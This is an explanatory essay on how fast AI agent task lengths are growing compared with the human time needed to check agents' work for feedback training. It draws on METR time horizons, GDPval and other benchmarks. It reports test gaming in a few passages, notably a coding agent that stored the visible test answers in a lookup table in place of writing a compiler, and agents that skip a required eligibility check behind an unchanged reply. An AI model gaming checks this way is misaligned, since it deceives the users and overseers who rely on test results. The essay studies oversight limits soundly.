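# Projecting when AI agent tasks will outrun the time humans can spend checking them

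## Why training on human feedback depends on how long checking takes

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent repairing a program reads the files, edits some of them, runs the tests, looks at the errors and tries again, sometimes for hours before it reports back. AI companies train these models partly on human judgment. People assess samples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. This works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad quickly enough to do it often.

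Training on human feedback becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. A person may need many hours to check a run that replaces a week of skilled work, and people do not read faster as models improve. At some point, called the crossover date, the human checks needed for a round of training may require more money or expert time than is available. Estimating that date requires knowing how fast tasks are lengthening, how long one check takes, how many checks training needs, and how large the budget is. Dates calculated this way are illustrations of the assumptions behind them, not published forecasts.

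### How human judgments become a reward

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a trajectory (also called a "transcript" or "trace") as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

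In feedback-based training, people's judgments of a model's behaviour set its reward, either directly or through a second model trained to predict those judgments. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a high numerical reward. Somebody has to define that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. For example, it is hard to write a formula that determines from a robot's sensor readings whether a table is clean. A person could watch the robot and assign the reward by eye, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged that this would take too much human time to be practical.

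People judge a small part of the agent's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments for the rest. Software cuts short clips from the agent's trajectories in its environment and shows a person two at a time. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips that people preferred, and the agent trains against those scores as if they were the true reward. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour and the reward model keeps learning from their judgments.

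The link between scores and choices is a short formula. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observed and did at moment $t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for that moment, then the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

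Equal totals give even odds, and a lead of one point gives the option with the higher total about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The training took little human effort. The clips were one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari video games in the study, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and human labour, at the US minimum wage, about $36.

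From the start, people scored only some of the runs, and a reward model scored the rest. That can continue as agent tasks grow, but people may not be able to score enough runs well enough for the reward model to learn the right thing.

Developers also have to keep collecting judgments throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the agent later behaved in ways the comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model scored that behaviour wrongly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. People have to judge the model's behaviour again each time it changes, and it changes a good deal when the model takes on longer tasks.

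Language models are trained the same way, with text in place of video. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a process in which an annotator picks between two answers to a question, a reward model learns from many such picks, and reinforcement learning then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data. This saves computation but no human time, because the preferences still have to be collected. Increasingly they come from other AI models. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) notes that AI judges are widely used as proxies for human feedback and as reward sources in agent training. These judges still need people, though fewer of them. Anthropic's guide calls human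 grading the gold standard, though slow and expensive, and says that AI graders need to be calibrated against it.

The samples of AI behavior that people have to judge have grown longer since 2017. Christiano and colleagues found that people judging very short clips spent most of their time working out what was happening, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. As an illustration, if comparing two agent runs took two hours instead of four seconds, the 700 comparisons that once took about 47 minutes would take 1,400 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time work for one person.

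### Judging the product or judging the run

The obvious way to save time is an outcome check, in which a person judges only the finished product and doesn't read the run. In a full-trajectory check, the person also judges how the agent worked, which takes far longer.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows what automated tests can miss. Coding agents were asked to build a compiler for the C language, a program that turns C source code into instructions a machine can run. The agents could see only some of the tests. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then recognised each test program and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same session, the agent had written a real compiler,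 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests, but the search software discarded it because the table scored higher. Training that rewarded visible test results would push a model in the same direction. A person reading the trajectory would have seen the agent feeding the test programs to GCC, and no user who wanted a compiler would have accepted that.

In this case the visible tests were too weak, and the held-out tests exposed the table without anyone reading the run. Zhao and colleagues found such deliberate exploits to be rare. More often, the agents built features that worked individually but failed in combination. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and held-out results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues observe that agents now write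 more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only check. If the gap keeps growing with program size, that check will become less trustworthy on the long tasks where reading the run takes longest.

Better tests also have a limit, because some faults don't show in the final product. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. In one kind of fault, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required check that the customer is eligible, and its reply to the customer is identical to the one in the correct run. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply could not tell faulty runs of this kind from the clean runs they came from, and flagged both equally often. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, caught all 200 faults that left the reply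 unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. The runs were only about six steps long, so the result is little guide to how well anyone would do on a run of thousands. But a person who saw only the request and the reply would also be unable to detect these faults, because the evidence of them is in the steps.

How much this matters depends on what the user cares about. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found widespread breaches of the required procedure in customer-service runs with a perfect outcome score, but the most common breach was a formality in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. Skipping an eligibility check before paying out money is more serious.

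A person can also examine the product carefully without reading the run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review code changes by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, some for poor style and some because the code did not fix the problem. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Human review caught problems that the tests missed, but noise made each judgment less useful to a reward model, so training needs more of them.

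### Two lines that cross

Jan Leike, who helped design the 2017 method and has since led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, illustrated the problem with a simple graph in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk dated 26 February 2023 (Leike, 2023). It shows that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines meet.

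While people have enough time to check a model's work, they can tell whether it is good, and the reward model learns from accurate verdicts. Once checking takes longer than the time they have, their verdicts are partly guesses or reflect how good the work looks. The model still trains on those verdicts, and nothing in the procedure shows that they have become less reliable.

The human line is higher than it may seem, because judging is usually easier than doing. Leike's examples were that spectators can see who is winning at a sport they could never play at that level, and that people can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. Leike allowed for exceptions, notably in cryptography. But easier judging only raises the flat line, so the rising line still reaches it later.

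Once tasks take too long for people to check, it is risky to count on a reward model trained on human judgments of easy tasks to score hard ones correctly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) reports a test of this idea by analogy, in which a small AI model stood in for the human and a much larger model learned from its imperfect labels. The large model clearly outperformed the small one on a range of language tasks, but barely did so on reward modelling. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but also noted that people are not small language models, so the result is far from proof.

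Leike's picture has no units, so it can't be used to project a date. That requires a measure of difficulty that works for both lines, and the usual choice is time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do the task. This is compared with the hours a person needs to check the result.

### Lack of time and lack of understanding

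Measuring difficulty in hours helps distinguish two ways human evaluation can fail. The evaluator may lack time, as when an engineer could judge a run correctly in two days but the budget allows only half an hour. Or the evaluator may lack the understanding to judge the work, even after a month. More money helps with the first problem because it buys more hours or more engineers, but it doesn't help when even the best available expert cannot follow the work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the second problem, arguing that a system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to understand, with flaws too subtle for them to catch.

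There is some reason to think that people will run out of time to check AI work before they lose the ability to understand it. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what the models produced, and that many current methods would stop working in the same way once they couldn't. The same essay mentions that Claude was by then doing most of the transcript reading for Anthropic's alignment research. This fits the idea that time runs out first, since people handed over most of the reading while they could still understand the transcripts, but they may have done so because using the AI was convenient and not because they lacked the time.

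The two failures are hard to separate, though. People can often gain the understanding they lack by taking longer. An engineer who does not know a codebase can learn it, for example, but the check then takes more time. Under a deadline, too little time leads to wrong answers. Leike's 2024 talk describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether an AI model's solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. As ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at getting the right answer, the human judges became less accurate, and may have become slower as well. When the researchers instead trained the model to write solutions that a small AI checker could verify, the judges became more accurate and took less time. The problems were always within the judges' ability, but the training changed how much work it took to follow a solution, which affected both accuracy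 and time.

A projection in hours therefore captures much of the understanding problem, because work that is harder to understand takes longer to check. But it leaves out work that no evaluator could judge correctly, however long they spent. If agents start producing such work while developers can still afford human checks, feedback-based training will break down before the crossover date calculated from hours alone.

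## Measured growth in the length of tasks agents complete

Most of the evidence on how fast agent tasks are lengthening comes from METR. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, so a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 can go on the same graph. Ordinary benchmarks report a percentage score, and leading models now reach the top of a new benchmark too quickly for the scores to form a long series.

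### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and getting a tool that tests trading strategies to run many times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task, so each one needs a clear test of success.

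The researchers then timed skilled professionals doing the tasks. They used more than 800 of these attempts, called baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. They failed more often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

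$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

For example, suppose a fit using natural logarithms gives $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 0.86. The predicted success rate is then 80% on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

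The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. If the points lie near a straight line, growth is exponential, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

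### Doubling times have shortened

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days (about seven months) over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending this trend, they projected that AI would reach one-month tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That projection is now out of date. Even when it was made, o3 lay above the trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

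METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. The old task set had given 165 days for the period since 2023. Part of the difference came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

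Within weeks, the new set had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. When a model fails so few tasks, its limit is hard to estimate. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

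METR's next update used new and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026 and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, models would reach one-month tasks in the second half of 2027.

The growth rate calculated from the headline figures depends on which two are compared. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, while the rise from about one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours implies a little over four. The first comparison is less trustworthy because the interval around the 12-hour estimate is so wide, but both comparisons mix different sets of tasks. A fit across many models is a better guide than a comparison of any two.

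Cotra's forecasts show that even specialists find this growth hard to predict. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, although she had doubted that anyone could build tasks to measure the true value.

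The November update also included work that software cannot score, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but these grades can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

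METR can measure the trend precisely only on tasks where software can check whether the work succeeded, which are the tasks where training needs people least. Using the trend to project human checking means assuming that it also applies to work that needs human judgment. Agents' weaker results on judgment tasks suggest that the projection for such work should at least start from a shorter task length.

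### What the number does not mean

In January 2026 METR published a note on how people misread time horizons, written by Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors. A time horizon is the amount of uninterrupted human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. Running time matters for another input to the projection, the number of runs people would have to check, because OpenAI's researchers already average 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time each per day.

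Estimates of task length have wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Earlier intervals had generally extended by a factor of about two above and below the estimate.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error in the task lengths tends to shift every model's horizon in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by rerunning the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference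 between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

A doubling may also not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI instead of assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. That can't explain the pace since then, because the best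 horizons have been above this range. In METR's January 2026 figures, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. This is a doubling every 3.7 months.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. In one set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, was unrelated to whether the model succeeded, and Kwa did not know why. METR's figure is suitable for software but a poor guide to much other work, so a projection needs a horizon for the kind of work that developers are training the model to do.

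### Fifty, eighty and ninety-nine per cent

Many users want an agent that succeeds more than half the time. The formula gives a horizon for other success rates as well. Setting $p$ to 80% and rearranging gives

$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

The 4 is the odds at an 80% success rate (four to one). When the curve is shallow (small $\beta$), the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, and its doubling time was 204 days, almost the same as for the 50% horizon.

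The 50% and 80% horizons may have diverged since. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the faster trend, pointed out that the 80% horizons of models after o3 had returned to their older, slower growth rate while the 50% horizons kept speeding up. One proposed explanation was that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates. This is hard to settle because METR derives both horizons from a single two-parameter curve. Kwa explains that improvement on very long tasks flattens a model's curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the model has become no worse at short tasks.

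Researchers cannot yet measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

A 50% success rate is the sensible one to use for projecting training costs. Training is most useful on tasks where an agent's results are mixed, because an agent that nearly always succeeds at a task has little left to learn from it, and one that nearly always fails gives the evaluators few good runs to reward. The 50% horizon is roughly the length of those mixed-result tasks.

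### Horizons in real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a second kind of evidence, from tasks the company's researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that, without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed what they delegated in those months, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better.

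Agents' success depended on the type of task as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of their checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model).

METR's formula makes these figures roughly comparable with its own. The calculation treats each band as a single task length, its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and draws the curve through the two success rates. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are illustrative, since each curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October 50% horizon for delegated work is only about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR found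 for the best public models.

The writer Ramez Naam attacks the standard forecasts mainly on the basis of this gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80% horizons found inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from benchmarks. He makes these estimates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style hours. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter than the 26.7 hours he estimates for the leading model of 1 September. (The 26.7 hours is his own conversion and is unrelated to METR's 27.) Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

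Naam lists three replies from critics. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure, and converting an index into hours can indeed introduce errors. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that released data. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which is between OpenAI and the leading model, but not the 33-fold gap, which is between estimates for the same models.

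The third reply, that some real tasks are impossible, is a reasonable objection to the 80% figures. People had completed most of METR's tasks, or at least most of the shorter ones, but a researcher may easily delegate a task that can't be done. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 80% on them.

The two sets of figures may also differ because they are based on how long different groups of people take. METR's times come from people new to the project, such as a freelance contractor in the first week. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the code's maintainers did, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, who know the code, a twelvefold gap at 50% success is within that range. The same agent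 could therefore have a horizon of 27 hours measured by newcomers' times and two hours measured by those of people who know the code.

Naam's evidence is therefore a stronger reason to lower the starting length than to reject the trend. In the 2025 paper, agents likewise did worse on "messier" tasks, with less clear feedback, than on tidy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The slow growth Naam finds at 80% success is a better argument against the trend. If that slow growth lasts, agents will be attempting week-long tasks well before anyone can trust them with an hour's work, and training will produce many long, flawed runs for people to judge.

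### The cost of timing people

Measurements get more expensive as models improve, because people have to complete longer tasks by hand to set the baselines. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimates that getting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design. That is more time than all the baselines in the 2025 paper took.

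If each new set of tasks has to keep up with the models, the cost of baselines grows as fast as the horizon, or tenfold a year at 3.6 months per doubling. Completing a set also takes a long time, so models may outgrow it before it is ready.

To save time, METR estimated how long people would take on most of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 set, and timed people on only five. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. Timing long tasks and checking agents' work on them both require days of attention from people skilled enough to do the tasks, and that attention is scarce.

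### Whether the pace will hold

One argument for still faster growth is that AI now helps build AI. If better models keep shortening the time to the next model, the doubling time will keep shrinking. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

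nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, doubts that the process is compounding. In a comment from November 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the blogger observes that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company had one jump and roughly steady progress before and after it. Anthropic's may just be the same change in training methods, arriving later. METR's assessment cannot rule this out, because it was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

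More abstractly, an AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on task length, so its horizon would be infinite. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date must at some point rise faster than an exponential. Kwa thinks this is a good argument but warns that there is little data on how the curve will bend. In one well-known model of AI timelines, changing only the assumption about the curve's shape moved the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

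Cotra suggests that because very long projects usually consist of shorter pieces, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since even well-organised projects benefit from people who understand the whole. But if it works for many software projects, the length of tasks agents can complete could jump from weeks to years, skipping the doublings in between.

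The main argument for a slowdown is that AI companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly once it takes a large share of their computing budgets. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up quickly because it had used little of those budgets. The post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far, though a line fitted across several years would be slow to reveal a recent change.

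Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

### Starting lengths and doubling times for a projection

The evidence supports two starting lengths for late 2026 and three doubling times.

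| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length, software tasks with checkable answers | 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues, best public models at 50% success |
| Starting length, delegated research tasks | about 2 hours | curve through OpenAI's October success rates, at 50% success |
| Doubling time, central | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Doubling time, fast | 3 months | METR's January 2026 fit to models since 2024 |
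| Doubling time, slow | 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 |

The five-month doubling time inferred from OpenAI's figures lies between the central and slow cases. None of the three cases allows for growth to keep accelerating, so all three are conservative if Lifland and colleagues are right that it will.

The choice of starting length matters less than it seems to. The two values differ by a factor of 13.5, which is less than four doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the central pace. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead one projects. After two years, a 27-hour task grows to about 290 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and to about 2,700 hours if it is 3.6 months.

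Whichever starting length a projection uses, its hours for doing a task and for checking it have to come from the same kind of person. Comparing a newcomer's 27 hours of work with an insider's quick review would make checking look much faster, relative to doing the work, than it is.

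## How long it takes a person to check an agent's work

The checking ratio is the number of human hours it takes to check a piece of work, divided by the number it takes to do it. If an accountant prepares a set of accounts in ten hours and a colleague checks them in two, the ratio is 0.2. Multiplying the ratio by the length of a task gives the human time needed to check it once.

Few researchers have set out to measure this ratio. Most of the usable figures come from benchmarks whose designers paid people to grade agents' work and recorded how long the grading took.

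### Expert grading in GDPval

The most useful measurement comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the result is usually a file, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. To grade the models, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the result. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

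An appendix gives more exact times for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released. Doing a task took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The checking ratio is therefore 109/404, or 0.27.

That figure is approximate. Software recorded the review times, but the professionals themselves estimated how long the tasks take, and other experts vetted those estimates. A summary table in the same paper gives a mean length of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The 109 minutes also covers only the first time each expert graded a task, when they still had to learn what it involved. An expert who grades many attempts at the same task probably gets faster.

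The task time also comes from someone who already knew the job, while the review time comes from someone new to it. The newcomers whom Kwa and colleagues timed would usually take longer to do the task than someone who knew the job, so the ratio on METR's scale should be somewhat below 0.27. The difference may be modest, because GDPval's requests include most of the context.

A ratio of this size limits how much time an agent can save. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that if an expert reviews each result and redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 did not beat the human version, the expert works only 1.12 times faster than without the model. By the same formula, even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still have to review every result.

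Expert reviews are also noisy. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. When new experts looked at results that had lost to the human version, they rated GPT-5's version better 23% of the time. OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that the grader could replace an expert, because a grader could reach 66% by sharing the experts' taste in formatting while missing the same errors they miss. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

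### From eleven minutes to tens of hours

Other benchmarks give very different ratios. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and game development, that had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. An evaluator took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The ratio of checking time to professional working time was therefore 0.007, or 0.02 counting all three evaluators who judged each project.

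This is partly because evaluators had a limit of 20 minutes, and the benchmark left out work that is hard to judge on a web platform, such as back-end programming. But the main reason is probably that nearly all of the agents' work was bad. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. An evaluator can quickly reject an eight-second video if the client asked for eight minutes. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's experts. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest longer evaluations as one remedy. The ratio for a given kind of work may therefore rise as agents get better at it, even if the tasks stay the same length.

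At the other extreme, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Working with the papers' authors, the researchers split the reproductions into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. In early trials, an expert took tens of hours to grade a single attempt. For a cost comparison, the researchers assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour.

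That assumption looks optimistic. The average paper has 416 requirements, so 12 hours allows less than two minutes for each. At the full 15 minutes each, grading would take 104 hours. People who attempted some of the same reproductions worked on them for 48 hours. The ratio of grading time to working time is therefore 0.25 if grading takes 12 hours and 0.63 if it takes 30. Both ratios are probably too high for a complete reproduction, because the best human attempts scored only 41% after 48 hours.

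The grading time also leaves out the work of writing the requirements, which took many tens of hours per paper. A benchmark's designers write the requirements once and reuse them for every attempt, but developers who need a steady supply of new tasks for training would have to keep writing new ones.

### Reading the whole run

These figures are all for outcome checks. Nobody seems to have timed full-trajectory checks of long tasks, so the estimate here is an illustration based on assumed speeds.

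Suppose a person reads 240 words a minute. This fits the pace in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), where one reviewer screened 1,131 records in 1,176 minutes, or 1.04 minutes each, if a record is a title and abstract of about 250 words. Suppose also that an agent writes 50 tokens a second. A token is the unit of text that language models produce, and it is about three quarters of an English word. The number of hours a person needs to read one hour of the agent's output is then

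$$\frac{50 \times 60 \times 0.75}{240} \approx 9.4$$

If an agent takes three hours to finish a task that would take a person 27 hours, reading the run would take a person about 28 hours. That is about as long as doing the task by hand, so the checking ratio would be about 1.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, which leaves less to read, but the output of those programs adds to the record. Code and error logs take longer to read than prose, but a practised reader can skim the long repetitive stretches of a run. Faster hardware would not shorten the reading time, which depends on how much text the agent produces, not how fast.

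*SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents 20 software tasks that would take experts 40 to 400 hours, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Under the same assumptions, an agent that used all its time would leave 19 to 94 hours of reading. If the shortest task had the shortest limit and the longest task had the longest, the ratio of reading time to expert time would be 0.47 for the shortest task and 0.23 for the longest. Automatic checks graded the benchmark's 1,300 runs. If each run had lasted only two hours, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read them all.

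| Kind of check | Hours to do the task | Hours to check it | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict on freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | 28.9 | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| Expert review of office work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
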